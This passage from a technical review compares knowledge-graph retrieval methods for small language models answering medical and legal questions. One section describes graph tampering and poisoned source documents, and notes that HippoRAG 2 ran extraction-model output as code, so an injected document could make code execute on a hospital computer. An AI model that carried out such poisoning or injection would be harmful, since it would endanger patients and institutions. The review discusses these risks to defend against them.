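Public graphs and guidelines contain general rules, but many questions also depend on the particular patient or client. For example, the metformin rule can't be applied without the patient's latest GFR. Much of this information is already in database tables, and ordinary software can turn a row into a triple such as (patient 102, GFR on 3 March, 38) without a language model. Doctors' notes and lawyers' letters are harder to convert. Extraction can wrongly turn both "no history of breast cancer" and "mother had breast cancer" into (patient 102, has, breast cancer).

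A graph like this also needs access rules for every triple. Otherwise a question about one patient could reveal another patient's diagnosis, or a lawyer could see the file of a client on the other side of a case.

In *GraphRAG on Consumer Hardware*, Fernandes and Kanjilal (2026) tested whether ordinary hardware is adequate by running four models with 4-bit compression on a single 8-gigabyte graphics card. Their texts were ten files describing the tables of a hospital record system. Staff need these descriptions when they look for data. The study used no patient data.

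| Model | Time to build the graph | Entries found | Average answer score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 212 minutes | 1,172 | 2.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 204 minutes | 649 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 88 minutes | 330 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Failed after about 12 minutes | 16 | – |

The scores come from only three questions, and those for the two leading models are from the better of two search methods, so the ranking means little. The times are more informative. The full documentation has over 7,000 files, and processing them all at the same speed would take between six weeks and more than three months. The card in this test dates from 2017, and a newer one would be much faster.

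Phi-4-mini failed because it could not reliably produce the format the software required. Fernandes and Kanjilal conclude that about 7 billion parameters is the practical minimum. But RAGU worked with a 3-billion-parameter extractor, so success seems to depend on the model and the software as well as on size.

### Matching the graph to the question

Anuyah and colleagues tested the effect of merging graphs, using three that they extracted from research abstracts: one on type 2 diabetes, one on Alzheimer's disease, and one from papers on both. They wrote 100 multiple-choice questions from the joint graph and 110 from facts that appeared in both single-disease graphs. Seven models answered each set with and without the graphs. The table shows the accuracy of four of them, averaged over three temperatures.

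| Model and question set | Unaided | Diabetes graph | Alzheimer's graph | Joint graph | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, joint questions | 67% | 67% | 73% | 72% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, joint questions | 83% | 69% | 66% | 67% | 65% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B), joint questions | 79% | 83% | 88% | 84% | 87% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, joint questions | 95% | 86% | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B, shared-fact questions | 38% | 36% | 44% | 35% | 39% |
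| Llama-3.1-8B, shared-fact questions | 61% | 53% | 56% | 54% | 48% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (47B), shared-fact questions | 46% | 47% | 56% | 47% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, shared-fact questions | 56% | 58% | 59% | 52% | 54% |

Merging the three graphs rarely improved accuracy. Across all seven models and both question sets, accuracy with the merged graph was lower than with the Alzheimer's graph alone in eight of 14 comparisons, equal in three, and one point higher in three. This is probably because a larger graph returns more facts that are true and related to the topic but irrelevant to the question.

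Anuyah and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the graph's scope should match the question. The joint questions came from the joint graph, so the match was as close as possible, but that graph lowered the accuracy of five of the seven models. The Alzheimer's graph did better on average.

They also conclude that smaller models gain the most from a well-chosen graph. Mistral-7B gained up to six points, though the differences were not statistically significant. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of almost the same size, got worse with every graph on both sets, by as much as 18 points. A model's unaided accuracy seems to predict the effect better than its size does. On the joint questions, the two models that started below 80% gained from the joint graph, and the five that started above 80% lost. An institution should therefore test the graph with the exact model it plans to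 use, because results may differ even between models of the same size.

### Missing, outdated and tampered facts

A missing fact is easiest to notice when the system reports that it is missing. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) describes a small graph on a rare hormone disorder, with 160 entries and 252 relations that the researchers entered by hand. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to answer only from the graph and to say when the information was missing. Ten clinicians used the system on two cases each, and in three of the 20 uses it replied that the information was not in its knowledge base. It gave the same reply to the three clinicians who asked about malaria, which the graph did not cover.

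But that instruction is not a reliable safeguard. In a separate check of ten questions, the model answered one correctly although nothing in the retrieved triples supported the answer. It evidently relied on what it learned in training, which may be wrong for other questions. A related, true fact can also hide a gap, as in the metoclopramide example.

Wrong facts may do more damage than missing ones. Nishida and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with small extraction models trained for the task. GPT-4o-mini found 90% of the true relations, but only 38% of the relations it extracted were correct. The trained models found 70%, and 66% of theirs were correct. Answers based on the trained models' graph were better, scoring 23.6% against 16.9% when the system retrieved each entry with its neighbours. GPT-4o-mini was also worse at recognising the names of chemicals and diseases, so the comparison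 doesn't isolate the effect of wrong relations. The scoring also ignored false items in an answer, so it probably understates the harm from wrong facts.

If a fact in the graph is outdated, the model will confidently give an outdated answer that agrees with the graph. A source label alone won't reveal the problem, because the rule that patients with a GFR of 30 to 59 must not take metformin does appear in the old leaflet. The triple also needs the date the rule took effect and, once the rule changes, the date it ended. Software can then leave out expired triples or warn the reader about them. Legal graphs should keep expired triples, because a court may have to apply the law as it stood when the events took place.

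Tampering looks much the same to the reader. Someone with editing rights could change "contraindicated in" to "treats", or a false document could enter the collection from which the model extracts triples. The answering model may then repeat the false fact or answer from what it learned in training instead. Comparing a triple with the passage named in its source label reveals whether the triple was changed, but doesn't help if the passage itself is false. Institutions can limit the risk by accepting only documents from known publishers, recording who changed each triple, and requiring a second person to approve changes to doses and contraindications.

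The software that builds the graph can also be a security weakness. Komarov and colleagues found that the September 2025 version of HippoRAG 2 they examined ran parts of the extraction model's output as program code. If a document tricked the model into writing harmful code, that code could run on the hospital's own computer.

Expert time accounts for most of the cost of maintaining the graph. When a guideline changes, the system can re-extract and rescore only the affected passages, so the computing costs little. But if an expert needs one minute per triple, checking the roughly 19,000 triples added by the new diabetes edition would take about 317 hours, or eight working weeks. A hospital could reduce that time by checking only doses, contraindications and interactions by hand and showing the source passage for everything else.

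## Retrieving facts and getting a small model to use them

Suppose a patient takes warfarin to prevent blood clots, and a doctor wants to prescribe fluconazole for a fungal infection. Fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks down warfarin, so the warfarin stays in the blood longer and the risk of bleeding rises. Even if the knowledge graph contains both facts as triples, (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9) and (CYP2C9, metabolises, warfarin), the system still has to retrieve them, and the model has to conclude from them that the combination raises the risk of bleeding.

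### One question, step by step

The first step, entity linking, matches the words of the question to entries in the graph. A patient may write "I'm on Coumadin and they gave me Diflucan", using the brand names of warfarin and fluconazole, or mention only "a blood thinner", which could be any of several drugs. Software usually converts each name into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar names get similar numbers, and then picks the closest entry, which may be the wrong drug. If someone shortens fluconazole to "fluc" in a hurried note and the software picks flucloxacillin, an antibiotic that can weaken warfarin's effect, every later step uses the wrong drug and the final advice may be the opposite of what it should be.

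Next, the software works outwards from the linked entries, collecting triples. One step out from both drugs is enough here, because each of the two triples touches one of the drugs. If linking missed warfarin, one step from fluconazole would reach CYP2C9 but not warfarin. A second step would reach warfarin, along with every other drug that CYP2C9 metabolises.

Ranking orders the collected triples by relevance, and pruning discards the lowest-ranked ones. Relevance is usually measured by similarity to the question, which works badly here because the doctor never mentions an enzyme. The triple (fluconazole, treats, fungal infection) is closer to the doctor's wording than (fluconazole, inhibits, CYP2C9), so pruning may keep the first triple and discard the second, which is the important one. Ranking whole paths reduces this risk because the path through CYP2C9 contains both drug names.

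The software then turns the surviving triples into text. If the graph has only a vague relation such as "affects", the text doesn't show the direction of the effect. Rifampicin, another antibiotic, also affects CYP2C9, but it makes the enzyme more active and so lowers the level of warfarin. The text would describe both antibiotics in the same way, although they call for opposite changes in the warfarin dose.

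The prompt combines this text with the question and instructions. If the instructions restrict the model to the supplied facts, one missing triple breaks the chain of reasoning. If they allow the model to fill gaps from its training, the reader can't tell which part of the answer came from the graph.

Even with a perfect prompt, the model has to infer that less breakdown means more warfarin in the blood. A weak model may take "inhibits" to mean that fluconazole weakens warfarin, and suggest a higher dose. That answer could cause a serious bleed even though it would cite two correct triples.

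### How the main methods search

The simplest method looks up whatever is directly linked to the things named in the question. *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models* (Soman, Rose et al., 2024) describes one such system, KG-RAG, which uses SPOKE. GPT-3.5 extracts disease names from the question, and an embedding model finds the matching entries. The software fetches their neighbours and keeps a triple only if its similarity to the question is in the top quarter for that disease and at least 0.5 (identical texts score 1). A template turns each remaining triple into a sentence such as "disease hypertension associates Gene VHL".

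The published version of KG-RAG looks only for diseases in the question. If the doctor asks only whether fluconazole is safe with warfarin, the software finds no disease and falls back on the five disease entries most similar to the whole question, so it might never retrieve CYP2C9. The extraction step also sends the question to an outside company's model, GPT-3.5, which a hospital would have to replace with a local one.

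KG-Rank, a 2024 method that uses UMLS, has a more elaborate ranking process. It collects triples around the medical terms in a question and orders them by similarity to the question or to a draft answer. A second model then processes each top-ranked triple together with the question to score the pair, which is slower but more precise than comparing embeddings.

MindMap, the method of Wen and colleagues, builds two evidence subgraphs, one of paths connecting the entities named in the question and one of those entities' neighbours. The model rewrites both as text, combines them with what it learned in training, and lays out its reasoning as a graph before it answers. Searching for connecting paths suits the warfarin question well because the path between the two drugs is the explanation.

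*HyKGE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model guess an answer before any search. The guess might mention CYP2C9 and bleeding, which are not in the question, giving the search two more places to start. The software takes only the names from the guess, so even if the model wrongly guesses that fluconazole speeds up CYP2C9, the search can still start from that enzyme.

HyKGE then looks for paths between every pair of names, including paths on which the arrows point towards each other. It needs these because some graphs store the second fact as (warfarin, metabolised by, CYP2C9). Both arrows then end at the enzyme, so a search that only follows arrows forwards can't get from one drug to the other. But many such paths are uninformative. In a sample prompt from the first version of the paper, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), kidney stones and gastric ulcer are connected only because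 both lead to a blood test for calcium. HyKGE therefore ranks the paths against fragments of the question and the guess. The guess seems to be essential, because without it HyKGE scored below the unaided model in all four exam comparisons that Jiang and colleagues ran.

Think-on-Graph gives the model control of the search. The model looks at the relations leading out of an entry, keeps the most promising ones, does the same for the entries they lead to, and then decides whether it has enough to answer. According to Dell'Oro, in *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, a 2026 thesis from Milan, the maximum number of model calls is

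2ND + D + 1

where N is the number of paths the model follows at once and D is their maximum length. With three of each, one question can take 22 calls. HyKGE needs two, and took about 20 seconds per question with GPT-3.5, compared with 7 for the unaided model.

Another option is to have the model write a database query. In Cypher, the query language of the Neo4j graph database, the warfarin question might become:

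```
MATCH (:Drug {name: "fluconazole"})-[:INHIBITS]->(e:Enzyme)
      -[:METABOLISES]->(:Drug {name: "warfarin"})
RETURN e.name
```

A correct query returns only the right fact. But if the graph stores the second relation in the other direction, this query returns nothing, and an empty result looks the same as a finding that the drugs don't interact. The model also needs a description of the graph's structure in its prompt, which takes up space. Soman and colleagues found that even slight changes to a prompt's wording could produce incorrect queries.

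Two further methods train a model to write paths. In Reasoning on Graphs, the model writes a sequence of relations, such as "inhibits, metabolises", and software looks for paths that fit it. In Dell'Oro's tests, 16% of these sequences matched nothing in the graph. Graph-Constrained Reasoning prevents this. The software lists every path within two steps of the things in the question, and at each point the model can only choose text that continues one of these paths. After "fluconazole inhibits", it can only name something that fluconazole inhibits in the graph. Every path it writes therefore exists in the graph, but may not be relevant. About 67% of the paths led to the answer by a direct route, compared with 49% for Reasoning on Graphs. The restriction requires control over how the model picks each word, which is easy with downloaded weights.

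### The steps that small models find hard

| Method | What selects the facts | What the language model must do besides answering |
|---|---|---|
| KG-RAG | Similarity of embeddings | Find the disease names in the question |
| KG-Rank | A ranking model | Find the medical terms |
| MindMap | Fixed search rules and pruning | Find the terms, rewrite and merge two subgraphs |
| HyKGE | A ranking model | Guess an answer that names the right things |
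| Think-on-Graph | The language model | Choose relations and entries repeatedly, and decide when to stop |
| Model-written query | The query | Write exact code for an unfamiliar database |
| Graph-Constrained Reasoning | The language model, within the graph | Write a relevant path, after special training |

Small specialised programs already do well at finding names in a question. The most demanding jobs are steering a search and writing code, because one bad choice spoils everything after it. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RJE*, measured how much model size matters when the model steers a search. They ran Think-on-Graph with four models on a set of multi-hop general-knowledge questions and compared it with their own method, RJE.

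| Model | Think-on-Graph | RJE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 17.6% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 35.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 39.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.4% | 77.1% |

ChatGPT without any graph scored 37.6% on these questions, higher than the two smallest models scored with Think-on-Graph. RJE narrows the gap by taking most of the sorting away from the language model. A separate ranking model, small enough to run on the same graphics card, picks the ten best paths. The language model then judges whether these are sufficient. It explores further only if they aren't, and only after the software has narrowed the relations to 30.

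RJE still depends on the language model's own search. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 41.1% when Lin and colleagues removed the exploration stage, and to 66.9% when they removed the ranking of paths. They also ran their test as if entity linking had already succeeded, but a hospital would have to do that linking itself. It would also have to collect questions with known answers for its own graph to train the ranking model.

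Results for Think-on-Graph vary widely between studies. On a simpler question set, Lin and colleagues report a score of 80.7% with GPT-4o-mini. On the same set, Dell'Oro found that GPT-4.1-nano produced no path for 77% of the questions, and the full GPT-4.1 produced none for 50% of a small sample. Software differences are a likely cause. A total score can conceal such failures, because when its search fails, Think-on-Graph answers from what the model learned in training. Anyone testing it should therefore record how often the search returns a path.

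### Reading the evidence

Finding the deciding fact doesn't guarantee a correct answer. The paper usually cited for this, *Sufficient Context* (Joren and colleagues, 2025), separates questions whose retrieved text is enough to answer them from those where it isn't. *Sufficient Context* found that strong models often make up an answer when the text is insufficient, according to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026). *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models* (Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran, 2025) cites the same paper for the finding that small models can answer wrongly even when a passage contains what they need.

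Alkiek and colleagues tested this on MedQA with five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters (figures are from the paper's 2026 revision). Giving the models five textbook passages per question raised their average accuracy from 64.3% to 68.1%. The weakest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, gained 6.7 points, while Qwen 3.5 4B, which started 27 points higher, gained only 0.6. This fits Anuyah and colleagues' graph tests, where models with high unaided accuracy had less room to improve and more accuracy to lose.

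GPT-5 then judged whether each question's passages contained the fact needed to answer it. It found that fact for 65% of the questions, but marked the passages as misleading for 22%. When the passages lacked the deciding fact, they turned about a third of the models' correct answers into wrong ones. Five unrelated study notes picked at random did less harm, lowering average accuracy by 2 points, probably because the models can more easily ignore a note on the wrong disease than a true statement about the right one.

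One question describes a woman with ulcerative colitis whose abdomen has become rigid and swollen. The right next step is a plain x-ray, because her colon may be dangerously enlarged and a colonoscopy could harm her. The retrieved passages contained the necessary fact in one sentence, among others about colonoscopy and biopsies. Without retrieved text, all five models got this question wrong on every attempt, choosing either a colonoscopy or a CT scan.

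Alkiek and colleagues also tested short notes that GPT-5 wrote from MedQA's training questions as an alternative to passages. Each note contains the relevant facts, a procedure for using them and a list of common mistakes. With the five most relevant notes, average accuracy rose to 74.9%. The notes had an advantage over the textbooks because GPT-5 wrote them for questions of the same kind, and they contained the deciding fact more often (77%). But on questions where both the notes and the passages contained that fact, the models corrected 65% of their wrong answers with the notes and 58% with the passages. So presentation makes some difference, though at least a third of the errors remained even when the text contained the deciding fact.

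These results partly support using triples, which also state facts directly. On MedQA questions that a model always got wrong, only the facts in the notes helped, and they corrected about 20% of the answers. The procedures and lists of mistakes helped where a model switched between options. Law was harder, and the notes raised accuracy on bar-exam questions by only 3.3 points, because a model that has the rule can still choose an option that differs from the right one in a single condition. On those questions, listing the common mistakes often helped more than stating the rule, but a graph of legal rules wouldn't normally contain such a list.

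Triples can also be too short to serve as evidence on their own. *EGT-KG* (2026), a method for answering scientific questions with small models, uses the graph to guide retrieval but keeps the original text as the evidence. For the warfarin question, the system could use the path through CYP2C9 to find the right paragraph of the prescribing information and give the model both the path and the paragraph.

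### When the graph contradicts the model

*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) lists three kinds of knowledge conflict. Retrieved text can contradict what the model learned in training, pieces of retrieved text can contradict one another, and a model can contradict itself when someone rewords the question. The first kind is the hardest for a graph system, because the model should follow the graph only when the graph is right.

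*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models get this wrong. The researchers gave models documents with altered answers, such as a drug dose multiplied by a factor from 0.1 to 10. Dell'Oro reports that GPT-4o then gave a wrong answer to 31% of the questions it had answered correctly unaided, and GPT-3.5 to 63%. Models followed the altered text less often when the change was large, but this offers little protection in medicine, where a dose that is wrong by half can look reasonable.

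Dell'Oro repeated the experiment with a knowledge graph and 1,462 general-knowledge questions. He replaced the answer to each question everywhere in that question's graph, altering it to one of four degrees. For example, he shifted years by 3, 30 or 100. In the most extreme version, he replaced names with meaningless eight-character strings. A 7-billion-parameter model found the paths, and GPT-4.1-nano, whose size OpenAI has not published, wrote the answers.

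| Graph | Graph-Constrained Reasoning: altered answer / original answer / neither | Reasoning on Graphs: altered answer / original answer / neither |
|---|---|---|
| Slight change | 64% / 10% / 26% | 50% / 21% / 30% |
| Significant change | 52% / 11% / 37% | 39% / 20% / 41% |
| Comical change | 63% / 10% / 27% | 42% / 25% / 33% |
| Meaningless strings | 24% / 21% / 55% | 7% / 35% / 58% |

With the unaltered graph, the two methods answered 87% and 80% correctly, compared with 58% for the unaided model. Resisting the altered graph would be right if the change were an error, but a model should follow the graph if the change is a new dose limit, and the model often failed to do that too. Many answers matched neither source, so a conflict can also lead a model to give an unrelated answer. Hospital graphs are full of codes, so the results for meaningless strings suggest that the software should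 print the name of a drug or disease in the prompt instead of its code.

Most of the errors occurred because the model failed to use correct facts it had been given. On the unaltered graph, Graph-Constrained Reasoning found at least one correct path for 95% of the questions, and 70% of the remaining errors occurred even though a correct path was in the prompt. When given such a path, GPT-4.1-nano corrected 84% of the answers it had got wrong unaided, but gave wrong answers to 5% of the questions it had got right. The 84% figure is probably too high. Dell'Oro checked 100 of the supposed unaided errors and found that 44 were acceptable answers missing from an incomplete or outdated answer key.

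The most direct evidence on a small open-weight model comes from *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026). Pham and Tran gave Llama-3.1-8B the same general-knowledge questions with four versions of the graph facts: correct, with the deciding triple missing, with a wrong triple in its place, and with both the correct and the wrong triple. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Llama scored 55.7 with the correct facts and −19.1 when a wrong triple replaced the deciding one.

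Even on questions that Llama answered correctly unaided, it stayed correct only 12% of the time when the graph supplied wrong facts. It gave a wrong answer about 20% of the time and abstained on the rest. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, was no safer. It scored −63.9 with wrong facts, far below Llama.

Some methods try to settle conflicts between the model and the retrieved text by measuring how much they disagree. AdaCAD compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the text, and gives the text more weight the more they differ. But the difference is just as large when the graph is right and the model wrong as when the reverse is true. In Pham and Tran's tests with wrong facts, AdaCAD gave the text almost the same weight whether Llama's own answer was correct (0.375) or not (0.367). On questions that Llama could answer unaided, AdaCAD raised the share of wrong answers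 from 20% to 70%. It was also the best method they tested when the graph was right, so anyone who tested only with a correct graph would have chosen it.

### Skipping retrieval, checking the evidence and abstaining

One way to keep the graph from turning correct answers into wrong ones is to skip retrieval when the model doesn't need it. This helps only if, on the skipped questions, retrieval would have made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Alkiek and colleagues suggest deciding by the model's confidence or by whether it gives the same answer several times, but they did not test either. Repetition is a risky signal because some models, such as medllama3-v20, often repeat the same wrong answer, and skipping retrieval would leave those errors in place. Always retrieving is safer for questions about drug interactions.

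A second remedy is to check that the evidence is sufficient before answering, as RJE does. For the warfarin question, ordinary software can do part of this check by testing whether the retrieved triples connect the two drugs. If they don't, the system can search further or pass the question to a pharmacist. It shouldn't conclude that the combination is safe, because the graph may lack the interaction.

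Retrieved evidence can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong, and small models are bad at detecting this. Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini (3.8B), Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all with 4-bit compression, on general-knowledge questions with five text passages each. In one version no passage contained the answer, and in another one passage gave a plausible wrong answer, such as the name of a different singer. The models should have abstained in both cases.

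| Method | Answered when evidence was missing | Answered when evidence was misleading | Correct answers lost when evidence was good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 6% | 58% | 0.2% |
| "Abstain if the context is insufficient" | Under 1% | 42% | 0% (the reference point) |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 0% | 38% | 5% |
| Compare with the model's unaided answer | Under 1% | 13% | 50% |
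| Check the passages against the unaided answer | Under 1% | 14% | 31% |

A simple instruction almost eliminated answers when evidence was missing, but the models still answered 42% of the questions whose evidence was misleading. They repeated the planted error in 63% of those answers and gave the right answer in only 3%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning barely helped, because the models were checking whether the passages contained an answer, and the misleading passages did contain one.

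The last two methods ask the model the same question without any passages. If it gives a confident answer that conflicts with the retrieved evidence, the system abstains. This catches many planted errors but also discards a third to a half of the good answers, because the unaided model was right on only 12% of the questions used in the misleading test. A disagreement often meant that the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right. An institution that installs a graph because its model lacks the facts will have the same problem.

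How sure a system should be before it answers depends on the cost of an error. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If the answer has probability q of being correct, its expected score is q − L(1 − q), which is positive only when

q > L / (1 + L)

Pham and Tran set L at 1, so their system answers whenever it estimates at least a 50% chance of being right. If a hospital considers the harm of a wrong answer about warfarin to be 19 times the benefit of a correct one, the threshold rises to 95%.

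Estimating q requires knowing how reliable the graph is. Pham and Tran's system first has the model write down its own relevant facts six times, since it tends to repeat facts it learned well and to vary its guesses. A small trained program then estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and adjusts it for the share of retrieved facts that are correct in the place where the system is used (π), compared with the share in its training data (π₀):

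new odds = old odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

The training data had correct facts in one case out of four, or odds of 1/3. If the program gives an answer from the graph a 60% chance of being right, its odds are 1.5. In a graph where 90% of retrieved facts are correct, the odds become 1.5 × 9 / (1/3) = 40.5, or about 98%. If only 10% were correct, the chance would fall to 33% and the system would abstain. A hospital can estimate π, the share of retrieved facts that are correct, by having an expert check a sample. π may differ sharply within one graph, and newly extracted triples, like those in Hu and colleagues' diabetes graph, need a lower value than a hand-checked table of interactions.

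This approach raised Llama's average score across the four versions of the graph from 27.5 to 35.0, but it did not help with law. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 11.4 when it only read the retrieved text and 2.0 with the full system. Unaided, the model was wrong on 60% of these questions, so its own facts were of little use for checking the text. The method therefore works best for well-known facts, which a small model is most likely to get right without the graph.

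### Letting the graph compute the answer

For some questions the language model doesn't need to decide anything. A programmer can write the interaction query once, test it, and leave two blanks for the drug names. The software fills in fluconazole and warfarin, runs the query and gets the path through CYP2C9. A pharmacist has already written the warning for this type of path. The model only has to find the drug names in the question and, if the hospital wants, phrase the result for the reader. Conventional interaction checkers work in much the same way, but without a conversational interface.

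This removes the two hardest jobs for a small model, directing the search and reasoning about the result. It also works well for calculations, such as checking whether a company's losses have reached a third of its capital, because software gets the same result every time.

The model can still introduce an error when it phrases the result, for example by dropping the word "not" or changing a dose, so a fixed sentence is safer for severe warnings. If the model writes the text, the software can check that both drug names and every number in the result appear unchanged, but this won't catch a reversed meaning.

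The approach only works for questions that someone has foreseen. It suits questions about interactions, contraindications, dose limits and filing deadlines, but not a patient's description of three vague symptoms. It also depends on entity linking, and the software should distinguish between "these drugs have no recorded interaction" and "one of these drugs could not be identified". If it returns the same empty result for both, the model may tell a patient that fluconazole is safe to take with their "blood thinner" when that phrase matched nothing in the graph.

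## The widest comparison: six methods on consultations, medical exams and a judicial exam

Most papers on knowledge-graph retrieval test one new method on one or two question sets, which makes their scores hard to compare. Yuan and colleagues rebuilt five published methods, added one of their own, and ran all six with the same few small models on nine test sets, including Chinese medical exams, patient consultations and the judicial exam collection JEC-QA. The gains on the exams were large, but the team extracted the graphs for those exams from the exam collections themselves, and their published extraction prompt includes the correct answer to each question. They don't say whether they excluded the test questions from the graphs.

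### How the comparison worked

KG-RAG, Think-on-Graph and MindMap search the graph in the ways described above. RoK first has the model reason about the question to find more names to look up. KG-GPT splits the question into clauses and searches for each one. Pilot, the team's own method, has the model state the question's main idea and also searches with that.

Llama2-7B answered the English questions, Qwen1.5-7B answered most of the Chinese ones, and Qwen2.5-7B answered the judicial exam. All three ran with 4-bit compression, much as they would on a clinic's own graphics card. The temperature was 0.8, probably higher than a clinic would choose. The team drew 500 questions at random from each of six categories of CMB-Exam. They also used 507 questions from ExplainCPE, 479 from JEC-QA, 700 conversations from GenMedGPT-5K and 500 from CMCQA.

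They mention no repeat runs. In the trials by Pinhanez and colleagues, a model's total score barely changed between runs even at temperature 0.7, so the exam totals are probably stable. Sample size matters more, because with 500 questions a score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way.

### Large gains on medical exams

With Qwen1.5-7B, every method raised accuracy in every category of CMB-Exam, though in three cases by less than half a point.

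| Category | Unaided | KG-RAG | Think-on-Graph | MindMap | RoK | KG-GPT | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 64.06% | 75.16% | 68.74% | 72.55% | 74.67% | 64.40% | 75.35% |
| Technicians | 56.71% | 71.31% | 63.73% | 70.54% | 71.67% | 58.63% | 72.95% |
| Nurses | 75.55% | 84.82% | 75.75% | 82.57% | 85.21% | 75.60% | 85.37% |
| Pharmacists | 63.93% | 76.53% | 71.14% | 76.75% | 77.78% | 68.40% | 77.35% |
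| Graduate entrance | 61.04% | 76.05% | 72.75% | 78.11% | 72.73% | 70.99% | 80.16% |
| Undergraduate courses | 64.13% | 74.84% | 67.74% | 74.55% | 73.63% | 66.33% | 76.91% |

Pilot scored highest in five of the six categories. On the graduate-entrance questions, it cut the error rate from 39% to 20%. Averaged over the six categories, Pilot gained 13.8 points, KG-RAG 12.2, RoK 11.7, MindMap 11.6, Think-on-Graph 5.7 and KG-GPT 3.2. Think-on-Graph's weak result is unsurprising because it relies on the model to guide the search, which small models do badly. More surprisingly, KG-RAG came within two points of Pilot by simply looking up triples that resemble the question.

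The larger Qwen2-72B gained much less from Pilot. Its score on the physicians' questions rose from 84.57% to 86.68%, about 2 points, compared with 11 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that a small model with a graph can match or beat some commercial models on specialised tasks. Pilot scored 80.16% on the graduate-entrance questions, compared with GPT-4o's 76.95%, but GPT-4o answered without the graph. The newer Qwen2.5-7B, also without the graph, scored 80.36%.

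### A fifth fewer errors on the judicial exam

On JEC-QA, Pilot raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 65.06% to 72.80%. These percentages correspond to 311 and 348 correct answers out of 478, one fewer than the stated number of questions. The number of errors therefore fell from 167 to 130:

relative cut in errors = (167 − 130) / 167 = 22%

The model still got 27% of the questions wrong. Its score of 72.80% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it could plausibly score between 69% and 77% on a different sample from the same collection.

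Chance is nevertheless a poor explanation for the gain, even though the paper gives only totals and not the numbers of fixed and broken answers. The unaided model got 167 questions wrong, so the graph can have fixed at most 167 answers. As the net gain was 37, it can have broken at most 130. The McNemar statistic is therefore at least

37² / (167 + 130) = 4.6

which is above the threshold of 3.84 even in this worst case.

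Zhong and colleagues report scores of 64% for unskilled people and 81% for skilled people. The graph raised the model's score from 65% to about halfway between the two. But 65% is suspiciously high for a small model without the graph, because about half the questions in the collection have more than one correct option. The questions have been online for years, so some may have been in Qwen2.5-7B's training data, or the sample may have contained mostly single-answer questions.

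### The same questions with a different graph

ExplainCPE is the most informative of the exams because the team tested the same model, Qwen1.5-7B, on the same questions with two different graphs. One was the Chinese medical graph that Wen and colleagues had published for use with consultations, and it covers only part of what the pharmacist exam requires. The team built the other graph for this exam.

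| Method | Graph for consultations | Purpose-built graph |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60.08% | 60.08% |
| KG-RAG | 58.22% | 69.88% |
| Think-on-Graph | 61.07% | 68.58% |
| MindMap | 56.92% | 70.68% |
| RoK | 58.29% | 74.63% |
| KG-GPT | 53.00% | 63.69% |
| Pilot | 55.93% | 73.26% |

With the consultation graph, five of the six methods did worse than the unaided model, and Think-on-Graph beat it by only about five questions. On average, the six methods scored 2.8 points below the unaided model. With the purpose-built graph, all six beat the unaided model, by an average of 10.0 points.

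(The highest score, 74.63%, can't come from all 507 questions, because no whole number of correct answers out of 507 gives that percentage. It fits at most 477 questions, with 356 correct. If the model had got all 30 missing questions wrong, its accuracy would have been 70%, which is still a clear gain.)

The other test sets show the same pattern. The next table shows how often a graph method beat the unaided model in accuracy or, for the two consultation sets, in similarity to a reference reply. It excludes JEC-QA, where Pilot also gained with a purpose-built graph.

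| Questions | Graph | Graph method did better |
|---|---|---|
| CMB-Exam, six categories | Extracted from the question collection | 36 of 36 times |
| ExplainCPE | Extracted from the question collection | 6 of 6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | Extracted from the question collection | 6 of 6 |
| ExplainCPE | Wen and colleagues' Chinese graph | 1 of 6 |
| CMCQA consultations | Wen and colleagues' Chinese graph | 0 of 6 |
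| GenMedGPT-5K consultations | Wen and colleagues' English graph | 3 of 6 |
| WebQSP and CWQ (general facts) | Freebase, a public graph | 1 of 2 |

The graph methods did better in all 48 comparisons where the team had extracted the graph from the question collection, but in only 5 of the 20 where someone else had made it.

Yuan and colleagues explain most of this differently. They argue that graph retrieval works on easier questions and fails on harder ones, and they point out that CMCQA and ExplainCPE have larger shares of multi-hop questions than CMB-Exam. Their own results don't fit this well. By their count, 74% of the GenMedGPT-5K questions are multi-hop, more than in ExplainCPE, yet they class GenMedGPT-5K among the easier sets. On general facts, MindMap lowered Llama2-7B's score on the mostly single-hop WebQSP from 43% to 31% and raised it on the multi-hop CWQ from 22% to 31%. On ExplainCPE,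 the result reversed while the difficulty of the questions stayed the same. They also mention graph quality as a cause, which seems the better explanation, but then it matters a great deal how the team made the good graphs.

### How test answers can get into a graph

According to the paper's appendix, the team used language models to extract triples "from the datasets". The sample prompt instructs the model to read "the question description, all options, and the correct answer" and then write triples related to the question. It has blanks for the question and its correct answer.

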